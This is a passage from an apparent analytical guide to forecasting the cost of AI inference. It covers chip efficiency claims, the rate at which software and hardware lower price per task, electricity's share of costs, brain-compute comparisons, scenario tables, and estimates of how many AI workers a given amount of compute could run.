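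They accept that this requires new algorithms designed for sparse signals, because removing connections from an existing ordinary model isn't enough. In the Loihi 2 experiment, for example, only about 35% of the model's weights were zero, so even a chip that skipped all of them would still have had to process the other 65% or so.

For AI workers in data centres, Olin-Ammentorp has the stronger case. Ordinary hardware already benefits from coarse sparsity (Kimi K2.6, for example, uses only 3% of its parameters for each token), and batching lets many requests share each read of the parameters. The case for event-driven chips is better in robots and sensors, where there is nothing to batch and much of the input doesn't change. Both programmes need memory and arithmetic in the same place.

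### Checking an announced gain

A forecaster can apply six tests before putting a new chip's advertised efficiency into a cost estimate.

- The chip should reach the same accuracy on a task of realistic difficulty. Olin-Ammentorp rejects demonstrations on MNIST, a 30-year-old collection of handwritten digits, because success there doesn't show that a method will scale.
- Both systems should produce text at the same speed for each user, and the GPU should run the largest batch which that speed allows. Otherwise the comparison may only show that one operator chose a bad setting.
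- The power should be measured, and it should cover the whole system, including converters, memory, host processors and cooling. Rated power can mislead in either direction. OpenAI rates its 2026 inference chip, Jalapeño, at 700 watts but measured no more than 550 in its tests, so dividing output by the rating understates the chip's efficiency by at least a fifth.
- The baseline should be a current chip, and the forecaster should allow for progress before the new one goes on sale. If conventional chips improve by 40% a year, a tenfold lead shrinks to 2.6-fold in four years.
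- Existing software should run on it. Samsung's memory with built-in arithmetic works with unmodified programs in the two most common AI frameworks, but Patel and Singh find that most commercial chips of this type have limited instructions and need special software.
- The maker needs a way to produce it in volume at a competitive price. Even a large company can fail at this: Tesla wound down its Dojo chip programme in 2025. With electricity at about 8% of the owner's cost, a chip that used a tenth of the energy but cost 10% more for the same output would make each token slightly more expensive.

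## Measure how fast software lowers the cost of a task

Better software can lower the cost of a workday on chips that operators already own. It can change three terms of the cost formula: FLOP per token, tokens per workday and utilisation.

### How software makes a model cheaper to run

The most direct method is to use a smaller model and train it for longer. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, while running the model takes 2. With N parameters, D training tokens and T tokens of use, the total is

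> 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

Suppose a model half the size reaches the same quality when trained on three times as much text. Training it takes 1.5 times as much computation, but running it takes half as much per token. The developer uses less computation overall once people have used the model for more than 3 × D tokens, where D is the number of tokens the larger model was trained on.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. It makes an existing ability cheaper to use but doesn't help build the first model that has it.

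A mixture-of-experts model, such as Kimi K2.6, divides its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were often the cheapest open models that could reach medium and high scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ordinary models remained cheaper for the lowest scores, perhaps because experts below a certain size are of little use.

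Lower precision shrinks a model's weights and can save energy. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) report in *Intelligence per Watt* that each step down in precision, as far as FP4, cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 when a machine answered one query at a time. The saving is likely to be smaller with large batches, since Chung and colleagues measured only an 11% saving from halving the precision.

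Developers can also compress the KV cache. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, and in the original design each head keeps its own record of every token. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one record. In Epoch AI's model of the GB200 rack, a batch of 870 requests takes 1.3 seconds. If the cache were eight times as large, rereading it would take 4 milliseconds per request instead of 0.5, and the batch would take 4.3 seconds.

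Speculative decoding also helps while memory is the bottleneck. Shorter reasoning can save more, because a reasoning answer in Chung and colleagues' tests used 23 times as much energy as a conversational one. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment on mathematical and scientific problems in which longer chains of reasoning were associated with lower accuracy. Some of the extra reasoning may be unnecessary, but models may also write more when a problem is too hard for them.

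Finally, an operator can send easy requests to small models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million queries and a router that chose the right model 80% of the time. The router cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59%, compared with sending every query to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The large model handled only 16 requests at a time, so an operator that handles more at once would probably save less.

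These savings don't simply multiply. Speculative decoding, for example, stops helping at batch sizes large enough to share each read of the weights across many requests. A forecaster therefore needs to measure the combined effect.

### Token prices at a fixed score

Epoch AI's March 2025 study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, reports the largest figures. For each of six tests, Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models and tracked the cheapest model that did at least as well as each score. It then fitted a line to the logarithm of the price per token over time. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score.

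In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond at 12 cents per million tokens. The price of reaching that score fell 312-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's own figure is 40-fold a year, because its fitted line starts above GPT-4's price and ends below Phi 4's.

The fastest price falls are based on the least data. For GPT-4o's score on the same test, Epoch AI fitted a line to four models released within seven months. Their price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, and the roughly 900-fold annual fall comes from extending that line to a full year. The slowest falls, about 9-fold a year, are for scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached, and they cover at least a year and a half. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

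### The price of a whole test

Gundlach and colleagues (November 2025, revised March 2026) priced whole test runs instead of tokens. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They took these prices from archived copies of the comparison site Artificial Analysis. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond between April 2024 and November 2025. They had only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software.

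They then fitted this equation separately for each test:

> log(price of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score is the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). It stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where a gain of a few points takes more computation than in the middle. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main results exclude any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

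The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals. Mock AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Test | All models | Open models | Open models, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32) | too few models | too few models |

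The second column covers only open models, whose prices should include little profit, in an attempt to remove the effect of competition. On GPQA Diamond, the prices of open models fell almost as fast as those of all models. On Mock AIME, they fell less than half as fast, which suggests that shrinking profit margins caused much of the overall fall there.

The last column removes the effect of cheaper hardware, leaving about 3-fold a year for algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year, so they divided by 1.43. But the trend they cite is a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave about 3.5-fold a year, a small difference compared with the confidence intervals.

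The choice of models matters much more. When they included every open model, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than it would have fallen from cheaper hardware alone. They suggest this is because developers design many models for other purposes, such as speed. The restricted sample is the right one for a cost forecast, because a buyer would choose the cheapest adequate model. However, it also favours models that happen to suit the test.

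Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues had earlier used a method that needs no correction for hardware. They compared the mid-2025 prices of old and new open models, all running on current hardware, and found that the price of achieving a fixed score fell 3- to 12-fold a year.

They give three reasons why their results are lower than Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that recent models use, their data begin a year later, after the first rush of price cuts, and they have nearly ten times as many models per test. Counting the extra tokens would probably change Epoch AI's figures little, because none of the cheapest models in its series was a reasoning model. The later start and the larger sample seem more important.

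### Why the best models became dearer

The price of reaching a fixed score can fall while the price of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best score keeps rising. Gundlach and colleagues give an example: if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next 1% of performance takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. Reaching the old score would then cost a tenth of its earlier price.

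They also estimated how much of the progress came from spending more. Among the models that offered the best value on GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the price of the test was held constant. Holding the price constant made less difference for software and mathematics. The rising trend is less certain than the falling one, since only five to seven models set records on each test.

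Ord argued that new abilities would carry lasting costs for each use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that these costs can be high at first but, citing the falling trend, doubts that they persist. A workday forecast would therefore apply the yearly fall in cost from the date when some model can first do the work.

### Token prices and chip rents in 2026

Both studies use prices, which became a worse guide to cost in 2026. Phillips reported in November that token prices had fallen while chip rents rose (*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, 2026). An index of what customers pay per million tokens fell from a peak of $2.07 in late May (Phillips, *The AI boom has a new complication*, 2026) to $0.65 by 21 November (Silicon Data, *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*). Between May and November, the spot rent of a B200 chip rose 28% and the rent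 on a 12-month contract rose 22% (TMTPost, *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*).

If token prices had followed the cost of rented chips, each chip would have needed to produce about four times as many tokens an hour in November as in May (3.2 × 1.28). Algorithmic progress of 3.2-fold a year would give only a 1.8-fold gain in six months.

A shift towards cheaper models explains part of the gap. Suppose a fifth of all tokens cost $5 per million and the rest cost 25 cents, for an average of $1.20. If the share of $5 tokens drops to a tenth, the average falls 40% to about 73 cents, although no model's price has changed. Longer sessions with AI agents also lower the average price, because much of their text is cached and sold at a discount.

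Companies also cut the prices of existing models. Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. As with Anthropic's cut in November, the price alone doesn't show how much of OpenAI's reduction came out of profit. 赵's *AI需求分化* ("AI demand diverges"), citing a JPMorgan analysis, reports that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 also became cheaper in September. Such cuts weaken the assumption that an open model's price is close to its cost. Gundlach and colleagues' data end before these cuts, but hosts may have had room to cut prices in 2025 too.

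Rents aren't a pure measure of cost either, because scarcity can raise the rent of an old chip without making it more expensive to own. In November, the rent for an A100, a chip from 2020, rose 4.4%, while average token prices fell 39% in a month (EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026)).

List prices are even less reliable, because they don't hold performance fixed. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a 60-fold fall in the price of a million input tokens, from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to the $1 that OpenAI first charged for Luna in 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) starts from the same $60 but reports a 600-fold fall, even though its comparison ends a year earlier, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 10 cents in February 2025.

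### Measures that don't use prices

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured accuracy per watt for models small enough to run on a local machine. The best combination of model and machine improved 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, and they attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1 as similar to their own figure of 3-fold a year, but the 3.1 covers two years, so the annual rate is about 1.8-fold.

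The factor of 3.1 is the increase in the share of queries that the models answered well, from 23% to 71%, not a fall in the cost of a fixed task. That share can't exceed 100%, so better answers could raise accuracy per watt by at most another factor of 1.4, a limit that doesn't apply to reductions in the cost of a fixed task.

Capability per parameter is closer to what a forecaster needs. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimates how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's scores, then divides that number by the model's actual parameter count. The highest ratio doubled every 3.3 months, or about 12-fold a year. The rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models, according to the paper. Cost may fall more slowly, because a smaller model may generate more tokens to solve the same problem.

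The estimated rate for training is slower. Tadepalli cites a study of 231 language models in which the training computation needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. If developers increase training text in proportion to model size, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training computation, so the same progress would reduce the computation for inference by a factor of only about 1.6 a year. Longer training, distillation and better serving methods would have to account for the rest of the 3-fold gain.

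A reasonable central estimate is that software will lower the cost of a task 3-fold a year for the next few years, with a range of about 1.5-fold to 7-fold. This estimate is for the cost of reaching a given test score, and the cost of real office work may fall more slowly.

### Reasons to expect a floor

A rate of 3.2-fold a year can't continue for long. After ten years it would make a task about 110,000 times cheaper. If all of that came from using fewer active parameters, Kimi K2.6's 32 billion would shrink to under 300,000. How soon the rate slows depends on what a model needs to do the work.

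Some facts, such as the year a museum was founded, can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model has to store them. Specifying a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models up to 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Across 93 open models, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size, although their GPQA Diamond scores rose by about two points a month.

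In earlier experiments that Li cites, models could store 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. Kimi's weights take up only 4 bits each. If those weights were already full of facts, better compression could at most halve the memory they need.

This mainly sets a minimum for memory. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones, so a model can store many facts and still do little arithmetic per token. It can also look facts up. The need to store facts probably raises the minimum cost much less for office work with a search engine than for a robot without an internet connection.

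Hard problems also take a minimum number of steps. A transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that for some problems, a chain of reasoning can raise accuracy above a certain level only if its tokens build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input. This holds however developers train the model.

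*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) began the systematic study of how long chains of thought must be. For the kind of simplified transformer it covers, multiplying two numbers, finding a median, or checking whether a string contains an even number of 1s takes a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input.

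However, an ordinary program does all three tasks at almost no cost, and a language model can call such a program. The proofs describe how the number of steps grows. Nobody has derived the minimum number of steps for a day of office work, and today's models could be far above it.

A third objection is that some of the measured progress may not be real. Developers know the public tests and can tune small models to them, which lowers the price of a score without making other work cheaper. Even without tuning, models with equal scores can differ in the quality of their work. In *PerfArena* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini cost 8 to 12 times less per correct program than GPT-6 Astra, but on one set of problems their programs took 2.8 and 3.6 times as long to run.

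### Reasons to expect ample room

However, small models have repeatedly matched much larger earlier ones. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Four years after GPT-3's release, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 64, according to Epoch AI's price data. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a home graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less.

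In July 2026, Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of the 23 tests OpenAI reported for both, at a fifth of the price. GPT-5.5 had been OpenAI's flagship eleven weeks earlier. However, Luna lost on the other 14 tests, and it scored 41% to GPT-5.5's 82% on a test of recall from long texts. A company that replaced GPT-5.5 with Luna would save money on some work but get worse results on the rest.

Researchers also have more methods to try. Gundlach and colleagues suggest models that produce many tokens in parallel, and recurrent networks, whose computation per token doesn't increase with the length of the text. They see room to improve ordinary techniques too, because the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little for the better models.

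Li's results suggest how both sides can be partly right. Developers keep fitting more reasoning into a given number of parameters, but not more facts. Software may therefore still lower the cost of office work a lot if most of that work depends on reasoning and on documents the model can read, but may lower it much less if the work depends on broad background knowledge that workers rarely look up.

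### What would locate the floor

A cost floor should show up first at the performance levels that models reached longest ago. There is a hint of this in Gundlach and colleagues' data. The price of the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold, or 1.2-fold after their hardware correction. But this may be because developers lost interest in making such weak models cheaper.

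A better test would follow one fixed set of tasks for several years. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't tune models to them, and long enough to resemble real work. Testers would run every model on the same chip at a sensible batch size and record the chip time and energy used per accepted result, counting what was spent on failed attempts. They would also need to let the models use search and ordinary programs, which reduce the need for stored facts and long reasoning.

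If developers kept trying to shrink the models but the cost stopped falling, it would be near the lowest that known methods allow for that level of work. Repeating the test without search would measure how much of the models' remaining size stores facts. Shortening the reasoning until accuracy dropped would give an upper limit on the number of reasoning steps the work needs. Testing harder tasks would show whether the minimum cost rises with difficulty. If it rose steeply, cost reductions on today's easier tasks would be a poor guide to the cost of work that AI can't yet do.

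## Combine the estimates into a cost forecast

A forecaster can start from SemiAnalysis' records, in which eight hours of analyst work cost about $7 to $30 in tokens for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The geometric midpoint is $14.50. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) describes the work as turning spreadsheets into dashboards, drawing charts, building financial models and analysing company earnings.

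Anthropic's list prices are $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but SemiAnalysis pays an average of about 99 cents per million tokens. Its coding agents read about 300 tokens for every one they write, and over 90% of the tokens they read come from the cache, at 50 cents per million. If 91% come from the cache, 300 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens cost $135 for new input, $137 for cached input and $25 for output, which averages 99 cents per million.

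The $14.50 price of a workday includes Anthropic's gross margin, which a cost forecast should exclude. Nishball and colleagues estimate that this margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in early 2026. At 70%, the workday costs Anthropic $4.35, or 30 cents per million tokens. That figure is plausible, since Kimi K2.6, probably a smaller model, costs the owner of a GB200 rack about 11 cents per million tokens with the prompt included.

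To split the $4.35 into hardware and electricity, a forecaster can use Epoch AI's cost model of a large data centre full of GB200 racks. Each megawatt of computers costs $8.5 million a year, including buildings, staff and the cost of capital. The computers draw 71% of their rated power on average, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, so

> 8,760 hours × 1,000 kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 ≈ $590,000 a year

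That is 7% of the total. At that share, the workday's cost splits into 30 cents for electricity and $4.05 for everything else, which the forecast treats as hardware. Thirty cents buys about 3.6 kilowatt-hours, or 13 million joules, roughly 23 times the energy a brain uses in eight hours. If Anthropic rents its chips, part of the $4.05 is the owner's profit and electricity's share is below 7%.

### Checks against other evidence

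Costs are far lower in some newer results. In *Buildrix* (2026), a test of AI agents on building engineering, an average run cost 58 cents. Engineers reported that the same tasks took them 8 to 160 hours, so the agents' cost for eight hours' worth of an engineer's work was between 3 and 58 cents. The agents scored 78 on average, compared with 84 for the engineers. But the comparison covers only eight tasks, and tasks with clear scoring rules may suit agents better than most office work.

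Requiring reliability raises the cost per solved task. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran each task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 63 cents per attempt and passed all three attempts on only 70.8% of tasks, so each task it solved reliably cost 3 × $0.63 ÷ 0.708 = $2.67. Gemini 3 Flash was less reliable, at 48.4%, but its attempts were so cheap that each reliably solved task cost 31 cents.

Longer tasks can also cost more per hour. By Ord's estimates, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. An eight-hour workday would cost $104 at the first rate and $960 at the second. The reply to Ord's essay argued that his method overstates these costs, and it probably does. The reply estimated the AI's cost at 3% of human cost, which is $29 a workday when compared with an engineer paid $120 an hour.

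OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for agents inside the company. In mid-August the median member of its research staff used over $600 of tokens a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. If the top tenth used at least $7,000 each and the next four tenths at least $600, the average was at least $940. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, so eight hours of running time cost at least $300. This is not the cost of a human-equivalent workday, because an agent can finish in minutes what takes a person a day. (The *Buildrix* runs took nine minutes on average.)

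The $14.50 workday may not apply to hard research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimates, very roughly, that each 1% improvement takes $2,500 of human labour, or about 16 hours at $150 an hour. According to The Decoder, METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on improving an already highly optimised entry, and they made only small contributions. At $14.50 a workday, half of one model's budget would buy 345 workdays, over 170 times what people need for a 1% gain. The forecast below therefore covers only work that AI can already do.

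### Three scenarios

The forecast needs a yearly rate for each factor. Hardware performance per dollar has risen about 30% a year, according to the trend that Gundlach and colleagues used, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the gain in energy efficiency at roughly 40%. Software is the third factor. The cost after t years is

> ($4.05 ÷ 1.3ᵗ + $0.30 ÷ 1.4ᵗ) ÷ S

where S is the total software gain by then. In the first scenario, software keeps lowering the cost of a task 3-fold a year. In the second, each year's gain, measured as a logarithm, is 80% of the previous year's. Software then gains 3-fold in the first year, 2.4-fold in the second and 2-fold in the third, and the total never exceeds 243-fold. In the last scenario, software stops improving today.

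| Software gains | Years | Fall from software | Fall from hardware and energy | Cost of a workday | Joules per workday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 5 | 243-fold | 3.8-fold | 0.5 cents | 10,000 |
| Slow | 5 | 40-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.9 cents | 61,000 |
| Stop | 5 | none | 3.8-fold | $1.15 | 2.4 million |
| Continue | 15 | 14 million-fold | 54-fold | under a millionth of a cent | 0.006 |
| Slow | 15 | 200-fold | 54-fold | 0.04 cents | 420 |
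| Stop | 15 | none | 54-fold | 8 cents | 84,000 |

Software progress accounts for most of the drop in cost over five years, unless it stops almost immediately. Hardware matters more over 15 years if software progress slows, because hardware gains keep compounding. Energy efficiency contributes little in the first five years. If it didn't improve at all, the cost in 2031 would be about 21% higher in every scenario.

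The last column lets us check the results against the brain, which uses about 580,000 joules in eight hours. A machine could use less, but 0.006 joules is a hundred million times less, which is too large a gap for that row to serve as a forecast. The slowing scenario's 15-year figure is also optimistic, at about 1,400 times below the brain. The five-year figures are more plausible.

Some evidence suggests that costs can fall faster than these rates imply. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which tests agents on 690 workplace tasks, Qwen3.5 beat GPT-4's 2024 result at about a hundredth of the cost. That is a 10-fold drop per year over two years, compared with 3.9-fold from software and hardware in the first scenario. But GPT-4's price included OpenAI's profit, so some of the difference may be due to a change in margins.

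A buyer's total bill will fall much less than the cost of inference. OpenAI advises businesses to include the cost of employee time, human review, retries and rework, then divide the total by the number of tasks that met the required standard. Ten minutes of review at $120 an hour costs $20. If the tokens for a workday cost $14.50, the buyer pays $34.50, and free tokens would reduce that by only 42%. Once inference costs a few cents, this buyer can save much more only if the AI's work needs less checking.

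### When electricity would dominate the bill

Suppose chips became 200 times more energy-efficient, roughly the room that Ho and colleagues found in CMOS, and nothing else changed. The electricity for a workday would fall from 30 cents to 0.15 cents, and the total from $4.35 to $4.05. In general, if electricity is a share s of the cost and efficiency improves by a factor g, the total falls by a factor of

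> 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ g)

With s at 7%, a 200-fold gain cuts total cost by a factor of 1.075, and free electricity would cut it by about the same. For the same gain to cut total cost 100-fold, electricity would have to make up 99.5% of the bill beforehand.

However, more efficient chips can also make hardware cheaper per operation. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a Rubin rack costs $38.10 per watt to buy and install, barely more than the $37.40 for a GB300 rack, although performance per watt more than doubled. If the cost per watt stayed the same, a 200-fold gain in operations per watt would also be a 200-fold gain in operations per dollar. Whether it stays the same depends on what chips cost to make and what their makers charge. Capital cost per watt usually rises from one generation to the next, so Nishball and colleagues find it puzzling that Nvidia didn't charge more. It also rises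 in the forecast above, by about 8% a year (1.4 ÷ 1.3).

The same comparison shows when electricity would become the larger cost. For each kilowatt of computers, it happens when

> electricity price × 0.71 × 1.14 > all other costs per hour

This condition doesn't depend on efficiency in FLOP per joule, which changes the work done per hour equally on both sides. In Epoch AI's model, the left side is 6.7 cents and the right side is 90 cents. To meet the condition, electricity would have to cost $1.12 per kilowatt-hour, or a kilowatt of computers would have to become about 13 times cheaper to own.

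Even without Nvidia's gross profit, hardware would still cost far more than electricity. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that this profit is about 29% of the cost of an AI data centre. Keeping the computers in use for longer would narrow the gap somewhat. Epoch AI calculates that a one-gigawatt site would cost $13 billion a year if its computers lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven, with electricity making up 4.5% and 8.4% of the total respectively.

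Electricity is more likely to become the main cost after energy efficiency stops improving. If hardware performance per dollar kept rising 30% a year while the energy per operation stayed the same, electricity would reach half the bill in about ten years. Chips near their efficiency limit would also go out of date more slowly, so owners could spread the purchase price over more years. The CMOS ceiling may therefore affect cost most after chips get close to it.

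### What the brain estimate adds

The brain's computation provides a separate way to estimate cost. Carlsmith's central estimate is that matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about what an H100 can do on 700 watts. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years costs 68 cents an hour, and its electricity adds 6 cents. By this estimate, human-level computation costs 74 cents an hour, or about $6 for an eight-hour workday.

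That leaves out most of the data centre. According to the cloud company Spheron, a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's model, the full cost of an H100 site was $10.8 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, each chip costs $1.54 an hour, or $12 a workday. At 10% utilisation, the work would take ten chips and cost $123 a workday.

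At the CMOS ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, the same 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 0.2 watts, a hundredth of the brain's power. Eight hours of electricity would cost about 0.014 cents. But if the chip still cost 68 cents an hour, the total hourly cost would fall only from 74 cents to 68.

On these figures, computing power need not make human-level AI unaffordable. If software as good as the brain's existed, and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were enough to run it, the chips would cost far less than a professional's wage. The figures don't show that anyone can write such software, or that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. Across Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain's mechanisms, the cost at full utilisation runs from 12 cents to about $1,200 a workday.

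Memory could cost more than arithmetic. Holding as much data as Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain stores would take 4 to 44 GB200 racks, which cost their owner roughly $540 to $5,900 an hour. Many copies of one AI worker could share that memory, but machines that each learned from their own work might not be able to.

The brain estimate isn't a minimum cost either, because models like GPT-5 already do some tasks with fewer FLOP/s. It is most useful for checking whether a price-based forecast is wildly wrong. The $4.35 from Anthropic's prices and the $12 to $123 from the brain are close for two methods with so little in common, although the brain estimates range so widely that some agreement was likely.

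### Carrying the uncertainty

A single figure for 2031 doesn't show how uncertain some of the inputs are. The table therefore varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. It starts from the five-year forecast of 0.47 cents, which assumes software improves 3-fold a year. The ranges are judgements, and the one for today's token price is wider than SemiAnalysis' $7 to $30 to allow for other kinds of office work.

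| Input | Range | Cost of a workday in 2031, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Software gain per year | 1.5- to 7-fold | 15 to 0.007 |
| Price of a workday's tokens today | $3 to $70 | 0.10 to 2.3 |
| Cost as a share of that price | 15% to 60% | 0.24 to 0.94 |
| Hardware performance per dollar, gain per year | 15% to 50% | 0.85 to 0.24 |
| Energy efficiency, total gain | none to 200-fold | 0.57 to 0.45 |

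Software progress affects the forecast most because its uncertainty compounds. A yearly improvement that could be 1.5-fold or 7-fold becomes a total of about 8-fold or 17,000-fold over five years. Energy efficiency, which physical limits constrain most directly, affects the forecast least.

To combine the ranges, the forecaster draws a random value for each input, calculates the cost, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the first four ranges in the table each have a 90% chance of containing the true value, the draws are independent, and overestimates and underestimates by the same factor are equally likely. The median cost is then about 0.3 cents, and 90% of the results fall between 0.004 and 22 cents. The software range accounts for about four fifths of the variance in the logarithm of the cost, and the range for today's token price accounts for most of the rest.

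The calculation above draws one software rate and uses it for all five years. Drawing a new rate each year would let fast and slow years cancel out, and software's range would shrink from a factor of 2,200 to about 30. That range would be too narrow, because the main source of uncertainty is a possible floor, which would slow progress in every year after developers reached it. Drawing each input independently also misses links between them. For example, if low costs lead companies to give AI harder work, tokens per workday may rise as the cost per token falls.

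The 90% range also excludes the $1.15 estimate for the scenario in which software stops improving. A forecaster who gives that scenario a 10% chance should first choose the scenario at random, then draw the rates within it. The hardware range could also be too narrow. In SemiAnalysis' tests, the best GB300 set-up produced 17 times as many tokens per second as the best H100 set-up at the same precision, and Nishball and colleagues estimate that each GB300 costs about 70% more to own. That makes each token 10 times cheaper after about three years, or 2.2 times cheaper each year. Rated speed rose much less, so most of the gain came from using the chips better. A forecaster should count that gain only once, as either hardware or software progress.

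### Mistakes that spoil a forecast

Lower precision is especially easy to count twice. When the GB300 used FP4, which the H100 lacks, its lead in the same tests rose from 17-fold to 32-fold. A forecaster who counts the full 32-fold lead as hardware progress, then applies a software trend that includes savings from models retrained for FP4, would be too optimistic by a factor of almost two. The error can be larger in calculations based on physical limits. Going from 700 watts on an H100 to 0.2 watts at the CMOS ceiling is a 3,300-fold gain, but a factor of 16 in that gain comes from switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers.

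A forecast also has to stop each trend at its ceiling. Energy efficiency that grows 40% a year improves 12-fold in a little over seven years, and 12-fold is the most that Frank and Edwards expect from conventional chips by the mid-2030s. If efficiency stayed flat after that, the cost in 15 years without software gains would be 10 cents instead of 8, and electricity would be a quarter of it. The difference is small only because the calculation still has hardware getting cheaper, and it would be much larger if hardware prices stopped falling too.

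Prices can move for reasons that have little to do with cost. Anthropic charged $15 and $75 per million input and output tokens for the Opus model it released in August 2025, and $5 and $25 for the one it released in late November. At that rate, the price would fall almost 40-fold a year. Yet Nishball and colleagues think Anthropic's margin on Opus rose, because its costs fell even more. Chip rents can also differ from costs. They calculate that the owner of a Rubin chip needs $4.92 an hour to earn a normal return, while a customer could pay up to $12.25 before a GB300 became the better deal for training. If demand pushes the rent towards the higher figure, most of the gain from the new chip will go to its owner and the customer's cost will barely fall.

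Finally, forecasters sometimes treat a bound as a prediction. For 10¹⁵ operations a second, the CMOS ceiling gives 0.2 watts, and the Landauer limit gives about 0.00002 watts if each operation erases eight bits. Both bounds can be correct even though they differ by a factor of about 10,000, and neither implies when hardware will reach it. To turn either into a prediction, a forecaster needs a rate of progress and a reason to think progress will continue that far.

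## Convert computing capacity into a number of AI workers

Estimates of how many AI workers a stock of chips could run all rest on one division:

> number of AI workers = computing capacity available ÷ capacity one worker needs

Stewart Hunter and Taylor use this formula in *Counting AGIs*, a project for a 2024 course on AI governance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for an AI that can do almost anything a human professional can.) Both quantities must be in the same unit. If the chips' capacity is in FLOP/s, a forecaster can divide it by the brain's FLOP/s, about 10¹⁵ on Carlsmith's central estimate. If it is in tokens per day, the forecaster can divide it by the tokens in one workday. That number is 240,000 at the pace of human thought, or 800,000 to 8 million based on GPT-5's token use on software tasks, with the workday measured by how long the tasks took people.

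In the token estimates, seven million AI workers means seven million human-equivalent workdays every day, however many copies of the model produce them.

### OpenAI in 2025

Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI could have run on GPT-5 in 2025. It first needed the number of tokens GPT-5 produced each day, which it calculated in two ways. From press reports, it inferred that OpenAI used computing capacity equal to about 480,000 H100 chips for inference, or 44% of its total. At realistic utilisation these could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The other calculation started from ChatGPT's estimated 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many again for business customers, they come to 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 19 trillion, which gives

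> 19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers
>
> 19 trillion ÷ (800,000 to 8 million) ≈ 2.4 to 24 million workers

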